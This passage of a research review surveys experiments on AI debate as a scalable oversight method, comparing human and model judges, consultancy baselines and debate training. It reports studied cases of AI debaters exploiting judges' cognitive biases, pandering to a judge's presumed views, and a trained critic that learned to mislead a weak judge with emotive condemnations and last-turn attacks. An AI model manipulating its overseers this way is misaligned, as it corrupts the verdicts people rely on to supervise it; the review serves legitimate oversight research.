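*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 507 human participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, including mirror molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true claim is that a US ban in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights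 and then gave up because they weren't viable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side in three turns of up to 100 words. It had no source text hidden from the judges and relied on what it had learned in training.

Each participant judged only one transcript. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group, a significant gain after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people in the consultancy group.

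These figures somewhat overstate debate's advantage, because the groups started ten points apart. A group that begins below 50% by bad luck will tend to score higher the second time even if its members just guess again. The final scores are only nine points apart, and a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −6 to 24 points.

The better evidence comes from the people who changed their minds. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. After a consultancy, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 switched away from it. People switched in either direction at about the same rate after a consultancy, but after a debate they mostly switched to the right answer, which wouldn't happen if they were just guessing again.

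Two other groups also read a debate and gave a verdict before going on to a discussion. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is a more reliable estimate than the 16-point gain in the headline result. In the main group, accuracy among people who began with a false general belief about the subject rose from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

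Carro and colleagues also tested whether seeing a debate about one claim helped people judge another claim on the same subject. The 89 people in this test scored 58.4%, close to the main group's score but not clearly better than chance. No outside expert checked the claims, and the questions were hard because the facts were obscure, not because the reasoning was difficult.

### Votes and juries

Majority voting was suggested in 2018 as one remedy for biased judges, and theorists have since proposed juries as a defence against judge hacking. Carro's team tested the idea by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking each group's majority verdict. The accuracy of these verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

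The researchers formed the juries on paper from existing answers, so the jurors never met. The result is also close to what we would expect if three judges were each right 58.6% of the time and made independent mistakes, in which case their majority would be right 62.8% of the time. Weighting by confidence led 47 of the 72 groups to the right answer, only two more than without it.

Real discussion didn't improve accuracy. Among people who talked in small groups after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

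Voting cancels out independent mistakes but makes shared ones worse. If a misleading argument leaves each judge with a 45% chance of being right, a majority of three will be right only 42.5% of the time. Training debaters to win would reward them for finding such arguments. Weighting votes by confidence is risky for the same reason. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, so a debater could learn to raise it too.

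### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models. With no instructions about what to believe, the judges scored as follows.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

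Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got about eight points worse after consultancy.

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models, but most of the models already knew the answers and had little room to improve, so the researchers instructed some models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model's score may depend mainly on how it handled these conflicting instructions.

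Panels of models had some of the same problems as human groups. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven drawn from different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Those panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not come from mixing the models.

### Debaters who exploit the judge

All the debaters so far were trying to persuade, but none was told to target a known weakness in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four such tactics in a preregistered experiment with 369 people. The judges read a debate between two models about who committed a crime in a detective story, without reading the story. In most of the debates, one side used a tactic:

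- Anchoring relies on people's tendency to stick with the first thing they hear.
- Verbosity makes an argument longer, because people tend to mistake length for quality.
- Fallacies, such as false dilemmas, work when the judge overlooks the bad logic.
- Jargon makes an argument sound expert without adding any substance.

On average, a tactic raised the share of verdicts for its side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had moved at least one of six model judges toward its side and none away from it, so the effect of a randomly chosen attempt might be smaller.

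The experiment shows that style can sway people who judge debates, but it isn't a fair test of whether an opponent can stop it. Liu and colleagues made each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's arguments and leaving the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore still answering the original version and couldn't point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, and debate depends on that kind of reply. The study also had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether the same tactics would work better without an opponent.

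Some of the results suggest that a reply might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been quicker to call it biased.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each one, so two of the stories may have been easier. Across all four, judges named the culprit only about half the time, so hiding the story from the judge was evidently not enough to make debate work.

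### Why the results differ

| Study | Who argued | What the judge had | Debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Hired writers | Story for 90 seconds, extracts | No clear gain | Extracts without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Hired writers | Story for up to five minutes, extracts | 72% | 75%, extracts without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | Quotations only | 84% | 74%, consultancy |
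| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 78% | 80%, consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with sources | Prior views on COVID-19 | 70% | 60%, consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary | GPT-3.5, one round | A chat with the model | 73% | 75%, the model alone |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Little knowledge of the subject | 58% | 49%, consultancy |

The results differ largely according to what debate was compared with. Debate did better than a consultant who was wrong half the time in three of four tests, but it did no better than extracts or the model's own answer in any of three tests. Those three also used only one or two rounds of debate, so it isn't clear whether the baseline or the short debates caused the weaker results.

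Debates helped most on tasks where a fact or quotation could settle the question and the judge had no other way to get it. In the 2023 experiment, a genuine quotation ended many disputes. The detective stories had no such quotations. Both sides interpreted the same clues, and the judge had to decide which inference was better. Many questions that need scalable oversight will also require the judge to choose between inferences.

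Better debaters may also explain part of the pattern. Adding an opponent made no difference with GPT-4 in 2023, but it did with GPT-4o and perhaps with Claude Opus 4.5. That would fit prediction 3, that judges become more accurate as debaters grow stronger, but the later studies also used different questions and judges. The only comparison on the same task is between GPT-4 and skilled human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with GPT-4 and 84% with the human debaters, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. None of these studies tested a range of debaters from weak to strong.

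Biased judges don't seem to be the main reason for the failures. Sceptics and mainstream judges gained equally from debates about COVID-19, and in Carro's experiment the people with false beliefs, who had the most to gain, improved the most. Biases that a debater can deliberately exploit matter more for training, but only the detective-story study looked for them.

Prediction 2, that debate beats consultancy, therefore has the best support, though only against a consultant forced to lie half the time. The evidence on prediction 1 is mixed. The 2022 studies found no gain. The two later experiments found before-and-after gains but had no control group that spent the same time reading a neutral summary or searching the web. In the 2023 experiment, judges deciding directly would have had to guess.

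The debaters in these studies were people or prompted models, and none had been trained against human judges. The researchers assigned the answers, whereas under the 2018 proposal the debaters choose their own. No human study in this group used problems on which the debaters and the judge had the same evidence but the debaters reasoned better.

These studies also haven't run the test that Irving and colleagues proposed for prediction 4, which is to track judges' bias as debates get longer. The detective stories would be a good place to start, if the opponent were allowed to answer the manipulation.

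## Experiments with model judges and untrained debaters

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace them with a model weaker than the debaters. They take questions with known answers, have a strong model argue for each side, show the transcript to the weaker model and compare its verdicts with the answer key. The debaters are ordinary chatbots following a prompt, and the debates don't change their weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This makes it easy to vary one thing at a time. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine sets of questions and used about five million model calls.

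The design may make debate look more effective than it is. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot told to defend a wrong answer may be a poor liar, as Kenton's team acknowledged.

### Debates about a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models debated the QuALITY stories in front of judges who saw only the arguments and verified quotations. Model judges picked the right one of two answers 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they had only the question. The 30 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% with only the question. Debate also beat consultancy. Judges read about the same amount in both, because the consultant had 300 words per turn and each debater had 150.

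Khan's team then made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by sampling several arguments and keeping the most convincing. The judges became more accurate. This matches prediction 3 and goes against common sense, which makes it the best single result for the programme in this group of experiments.

Kenton's team repeated the exercise on three tasks with a hidden article, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it read the article. These results give no reason to hold a debate about a source the supervisor can read.

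### Questions that both sides can see

A judge who can't see the text is a poor stand-in for a supervisor who has all the evidence but can't reason as well as the system being supervised. Kenton's team therefore added five text tasks, including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw and differed from them only in ability. Debate still beat consultancy, but whether it beat the judge answering alone depended on which model was judging.

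| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle rows as the most informative, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. That is reasonable, but only one of the two results is significant, and its p-value of 0.037 is no longer significant after a standard correction for running two tests. These results therefore give Prediction 1 very little support. Several of the same researchers later wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) that without information asymmetry, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

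Kenton's team suggested that the result was weak because developers tune chatbots to answer questions rather than to judge debates. This explanation is testable, because it implies that a judge with some training in judging debates should do better with a debate than alone.

The narrow gap between judge and debater is a recurring problem. Carro and colleagues attribute part of their mixed 2026 results with model judges to it.

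### Which consultant should debate have to beat?

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain why the usual consultant is so easy for debate to beat. A judge who always hears both sides should do better than one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side.

The coin flip that decides which answer the model defends is unrealistic, but a single model arguing for its answer is realistic enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in ordinary chatbot use, one person likewise decides whether to accept one model's answer.

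Kenton's team removed the coin flip by looking only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. They did the same for debate, where one debater defended its own answer and the other had to oppose it. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the visible-text questions and 71% of the image questions. Prediction 2 now did badly. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with the consultant than with the debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges again did better with the consultant.

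But overall accuracy doesn't show how often judges accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones. Judges went along with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. With a debate, they were somewhat worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts every answer is 84% accurate, and so is a judge who rejects 8 of the 16 wrong answers and 8 of the 84 right ones. If the verdicts are used as rewards, the model learns nothing from the first judge, because right and wrong answers get the same reward. The second judge accepts about 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, so the model gets more reward for being right.

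So the coin-flip consultant is too weak a comparison, and the sincere consultant is misleadingly strong because it credits consultancy with honesty the model already had. Training might instead produce a consultant that argues for whichever answer it can get the judge to accept. A commenter on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues suggested imitating such a consultant by generating eight arguments for each answer and submitting the one the judge finds most convincing. The commenter conceded that this unrealistically assumes the consultant knows the judge perfectly. A better experiment would train a consultant to be convincing, with a slight extra reward for being wrong, and test whether it stays honest. If it does, debate has much less to add.

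### Measuring the incentive to be honest

Sudhir's team wanted a measure that doesn't depend on how often the consultant lies. Their agent score difference is log t − log f, where t is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and f is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an agent has argued for that. If t is 0.8 and f is 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive difference means that an agent scores better by arguing for the true answer.

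For the experiments, they replaced the logarithm with a scoring rule that avoids infinities. Their formula then simplifies to 2(t − f), so a perfect score is 2. A judge who rewards truth and falsehood equally, such as the one in the example above who accepts everything, scores 0.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the agents had a calculator, but the judge never did.

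| Protocol | Agent score difference | Implied t − f |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate scored higher than every other method, including the judge alone, which gives prediction 1 a little support on questions where nothing was hidden. When both debaters speak at the same time, t and f add up to 1, as they do for a judge alone. So the scores mean that the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 81% alone and about 85% after such a debate.

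The collapse of consultancy is larger and harder to interpret. Unlike the one-argument protocol, consultancy lets the judge ask questions, and Sudhir and colleagues conclude that conversation makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the prompts also differed. Only the consultants were told that their arguments need not be correct, which may explain some of the gap.

Agent score difference is a better measure than judge accuracy for anyone who plans to use verdicts as rewards, because it measures what those rewards would teach. But it relies on today's models to imitate liars convincingly, and the average can be good even when a few dangerous lies earn high rewards, so Sudhir's team want later work to look at the worst cases. Judge accuracy is still the measure that matters for someone who will read one debate and act on it.

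### Do stronger debaters make better verdicts?

Khan's result on prediction 3 came from one set of stories with a hidden text. Kenton's team tested the prediction more widely, ranking five debaters by Elo rating, a chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters on hidden-text tasks, but the debaters' strength made little difference to accuracy on visible-text tasks. The debater with the right answer had an advantage at every level of skill, which fits the programme's core claim, though that advantage didn't clearly grow with skill on the visible-text tasks.

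Sudhir's team found that the reward for honesty in debates about visible problems was larger when the agents were more persuasive. The slope was even steeper when one agent gave a single argument and nobody replied. Both slopes are very noisy because there were so few agents. But if the pattern arises simply because better models are better at explaining true things, the opponent does not contribute to it.

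In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the judge as well as the debaters. They gave every model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, counting it as a win for the debaters if the judge got the answer wrong. They compared both ratings with the model's general ability, taken from a public leaderboard. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but as debaters they were neither more nor less likely to leave the judge with the wrong answer. Results were similar on two other tasks, and on a fourth neither rating changed much with general ability.

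Engels's team call the flat line promising, since very persuasive models did not fool the judge more often. They also say it is to be expected in an adversarial game, where the two sides' improvements cancel out. That is sensible, but the theory behind debate implies a different result. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, extra skill should help the honest side more, and verdicts should improve. The flat line rules out the decline in verdicts that common sense predicts, but it does not show the improvement that prediction 3 requires.

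The best-known number from this work is an estimate by Engels's team of the chance that a chain of oversight would succeed, with a trusted model supervising a stronger one, which then supervises one stronger still. For a final model rated 400 points above the first supervisor, the team estimated 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, such as spotting a backdoor in a program. Debate's success rate is the highest of the four, as Elasky and colleagues note, but this means little because a judge who picks sides at random wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The team also based its estimate on straight lines fitted to the ratings and did not run any chains.

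### Debaters who believe what they say

In all these experiments, the "liar" is whoever has to defend the answer marked wrong. But a model may believe a wrong answer, and then it isn't lying, so the claim that lying is hard doesn't apply to it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, separated sincerity from correctness by using questions with no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. Of 300 questions, 145 passed this filter, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the models' debates on them.

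All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro's team think this supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A more mundane explanation is that a debater defending its own belief may often have been defending the judge's belief too, because the judge was also a chatbot and chatbots probably share many moral opinions. On a given question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Carro's team recognise that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot, but they did not separate the effect of these beliefs from that of the debaters' sincerity. Scoring only the questions on which the debater and the judge disagree could separate the two.

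Two further findings raise concerns about debate. When Carro's team told a debater that the judge held the opposite view, the debater often switched to the side it thought the judge would like. Debaters choose their own answers in the 2018 design, so training would reward this switch if pandering works. The experiment leaves unclear whether it does, because the description of the judge was false and the judge had been told to be objective. In addition, when GPT-5 compared single arguments without knowing which ones the debaters believed, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant, so a judge who rewards those qualities would favour the insincere side.

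### Extra rounds and the last word

None of the experiments supported prediction 4, that extra rounds help. Kenton's team cut debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change, matching what Khan's team had found on the QuALITY stories. Sudhir's team compared two turns with four and found no difference either.

One defence of the programme, which predates these results, is that school mathematics may be too simple to show the benefit that the 2018 theory promises, as Sudhir and colleagues note. The defence is fair, but it will become less convincing unless somebody runs longer debates on questions that a short exchange can't settle. The debaters in these experiments also wrote more or less as they pleased, without the physics trials' rule that each round must narrow the dispute to a single claim. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine this looser format in *Investigating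 the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Speaking order matters more than the number of rounds, at least on some questions. Carro's team found that when debaters took turns, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Only the second speaker's final argument goes unanswered. Kenton's team found no significant difference in accuracy between taking turns and speaking at the same time.

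These findings are compatible. If the honest debater speaks second half the time, the advantage of the last word helps that debater as often as it hurts, and average accuracy barely changes. Moral dilemmas also give a judge less to base a decision on than factual questions do, so speaking order can have more influence. The order effect would still be a problem in training, because it would reward debaters for something unrelated to truth. Having both debaters write simultaneously removes the effect.

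### When the critic is a better judge than the judge

Elasky's team dropped both the hidden text and the assigned answers. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it would not have given. The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

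| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked the answer itself, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
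| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |

Debate made a clear difference in three pairings and none in the other two. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better with consultancy, which reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. The exact sizes of the gains therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

The points are on a scale called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. But a judge can score higher by approving and rejecting more evenly, without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, a judge who approves at random scores 0.50 by approving half of them and about 0.40 by approving 90%. Consultancy does make judges approve more answers, so some of debate's gain could come from this effect. Most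 of the gain seems to come from better judgement, because where debate helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by what they call a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the answer. The judge must also treat the critic's objection, such as an input on which the program supposedly fails, as a claim to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic said without checking it.

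This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Kenton's team that asking judges to reason step by step did not help and sometimes did harm. The team suspected that weak judges were ignoring better arguments in favour of their own worse ones. Perhaps the newer judges are good enough for their own checking to help.

The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of debate's effect. Where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left between 94% and 99% of verdicts unchanged. These problems were far harder than school mathematics, but hard problems can have simple refutations. For example, one failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap with debate on code, so the gain there didn't come only from giving the judge more model output.

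### A new condition or a retreat?

The claim that debate helps if the critic knows more than the judge can be tested. Elasky's team can measure the accuracy of both before any debate takes place, and the condition then rules out a gain where the critic is no more accurate than the judge. It also fits the results better than the usual reason for expecting critics to help, which is that debaters are better at checking answers than at producing them. That was true of the debater in all five pairings, but debate still failed in two of them.

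Researchers can also use the rate at which judges check answers to see whether a judge is doing its job, without looking at whether debate worked.

But the team found the condition by looking at these five pairings, so by Worrall's rule the same pairings can't count as evidence for it. They call it a hypothesis, not a law. The critic's lead and the judge's checking also failed together, so these results don't show which one mattered. In every pairing, the judge came from the same developer as the debater. The natural test is to pick new pairings in which the judge and debater come from different developers, including some where the critic has a lead but the judge doesn't check, and to write down the predicted gains before running the debates.

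The condition only mildly limits where debate applies, because the critic's lead over the judge should grow as models become more capable than their supervisors. Debate is more likely to fail when the judge checks the critic's objections, since these will also become harder to check.

The condition is hard to apply because measuring the critic's lead requires an answer key. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same work, gives research plans and long sequences of changes to a codebase as the cases where supervisors most need help. Those cases have no answer key, so someone would have to measure the lead on similar tasks that do have one and hope that it carries over.

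The result is closer to a retreat from the programme's core claim. The 2018 argument relied on debaters having a motive to expose lies, but the critic in this experiment is free to agree with the proposer and gets nothing for winning. Where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own, as it would if the judge had mostly adopted the verdict of a better-informed and honest adviser. Such an adviser is useful and takes fewer resources than a full debate, but it would work just as well if lying were easier than refuting a lie, so long as nobody was lying. If the critic is that reliable, developers could also let it set the rewards without a judge. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that nobody knows whether the critic will stay reliable once its own reward depends on the verdict.

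## Experiments that train models by debate

Prediction 5 is that training models to win debates makes their answers more likely to be true. The direct test is to train debaters with the judge's verdicts as the reward. A few groups have done this or something close to it, and their results conflict.

### Two early attempts

In 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the right answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. The two figures pool debaters of every strength and differ only in how much training the judge had received, so the gain can't be credited to better debaters. The debaters did become more persuasive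 with training, but this did not clearly make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate before a judge that was kept fixed. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of a speech, and the researchers continued the debate from each version to the end. Training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. As the debaters improved, the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants trained in a similar way produced no such rise.

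After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. The debaters that did best with this judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (the correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants). So the debaters had learned something more general than how to persuade one judge.

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from showing the judge arguments for both answers. The judge was right 68% of the time after reading one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% after a debate. Letting the debaters rebut each other therefore added at most two percentage points. Debates with one round, in which nobody could reply, did as well as debates with two.

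Neither experiment tested prediction 5, because both assigned each debater its answer. A model that has to defend answer B can learn to defend it better, but it can't learn to choose answer A instead.

### Selection as a substitute for training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated one by selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read every pair and gave a probability that the solution was right. The researchers used these scores to calculate what would happen under the following rules:

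1. For a given solution, the critic draws m critiques and keeps the one that lowers the judge's score the most.
2. The solution's value is the average score it receives against critiques chosen in this way.
3. The proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value.
4. The researchers check whether that solution is correct.

Raising n stands in for training the proposer, and raising m for training the critic. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, then with very large n and m the proposer ends up with the solution that maximises min_c J(a, c), which is the one that scores highest after the critique most damaging to it.

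The team tried this on 28 problems of three kinds: programming contest problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. On the programming problems, accuracy fell when the team selected the solutions that the judge rated highest without a critic. Adding one ordinary critique reversed the fall, and a critic also helped with Lean. On the puzzles, selection without a critic already raised accuracy by about 20 points. Selecting the harshest critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem.

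A rebuttal round helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on Lean. The gains on programs and puzzles didn't come just from producing more text, because proposers did worse when a similar amount of money went to extra thinking instead. On Lean, extra thinking was the better use of the money.

The null result for stronger critics matters to the core of the programme because the 2018 argument relies on an opponent that improves along with the liar. A follow-up comment on the Arcadia post may explain the result. It reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. If this explanation is right, most of the benefit comes from collecting several critiques and very little from the contest.

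With only 28 problems, the error margins were too wide to detect a small benefit from choosing stronger critiques, and Arcadia's team regard the question as open. Choosing stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because the stronger ones named an input on which the program failed.

One of Arcadia's examples shows how little the judge may check such an objection. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. According to the critique, the program gave 6 for three points in a row, starting from the middle, when the right answer was 4. The judge's probability that the program was right fell to zero, whereas a weaker critique had left it at 0.59. The program was indeed wrong, but the right answer is 5 (one step to reach an end, then four on average to reach the other). The judge reached the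 correct verdict based on a false number, and a critic that is rewarded either way has no incentive to get the number right.

Selection also works on one problem at a time and can only pick from what the model already writes, whereas training can take a rare trick that works on one problem and spread it to all of them. For cost reasons, Arcadia's debaters also could not reason privately, so critics would announce a flaw, work through it, withdraw it and announce another, which made the judge suspicious by the time they found a real one.

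### A critic that learned to mislead

Another group actually trained both roles in 2026, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each proposed solution was correct.

The proposer's accuracy rose throughout training. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the right answers, as the researchers had expected. Meanwhile, the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate in strong, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its last turn, when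 the proposer could no longer answer.

A model's answers can improve during training even as the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 30% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 42 of its verdicts are correct, but a right solution earns three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions.

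The rules of the game largely explain the critic's behaviour. The critic earned its reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was right, and it had the last word. If 90% of solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most 10% of debates, and only a misleading critic can win the rest. This is a problem for any game that rewards the critic for every rejection, because as training improves the proposer, an honest critic can win fewer debates and dishonest criticism becomes relatively more rewarding.

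The main comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the proposer alone. When they used the debaters' own model as the judge, the training methods produced nearly the same results, because that judge could recognise nearly every correct solution at the start of training.

### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and the other gives each a probability. They used QuALITY questions and started with two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final subclaim in place of a human.

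The estimator trained at every step to bring its probabilities closer to these models' verdicts. The prover trained at every fifth step, so it had at most 20 updates in a run of 100 steps. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, barely changed.

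Guan and Hou then tried models with three and eight billion parameters, which did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave estimates close to 50% each time even though it had access to the story.

They conclude that the failure is structural, a mismatch between what the game rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and not a result of the small scale. Their evidence can't support this, because the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy rewards, any of which could produce the same flat curves. The abstract also says that the models settled into degenerate strategies, but the prover hardly moved from its starting point, so it hadn't settled into any strategy. The theory describes what happens at equilibrium,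 which this run never came near.

The experiment does show how much the models must be able to do before the game can begin. The prover has to break a claim into relevant parts, and the estimator has to give sensible probabilities. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator first, on a clean set of subclaims, and letting the prover train against it only once its probabilities are reliable. This plan is sensible, and if the experiment failed again under it, that failure would be much more informative than the first.

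### Google DeepMind's experiment

The most substantial test of prediction 5 is the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it, after which the judge was weaker than the model it supervised. In the main comparison, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a reference model.

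One experiment compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), whose performance gives a rough upper limit for the other two methods. In the debate runs, a critic comments on the proposer's solution before the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The same model plays both proposer and critic under different prompts, and training in both roles updates its weights.

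The judge votes eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward is the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining fraction. If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Both players reason privately before they write, and the judge sees only what they choose to show. The critic also has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and loses reward for exceeding it.

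To detect judge hacking, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely verdicts track the truth:

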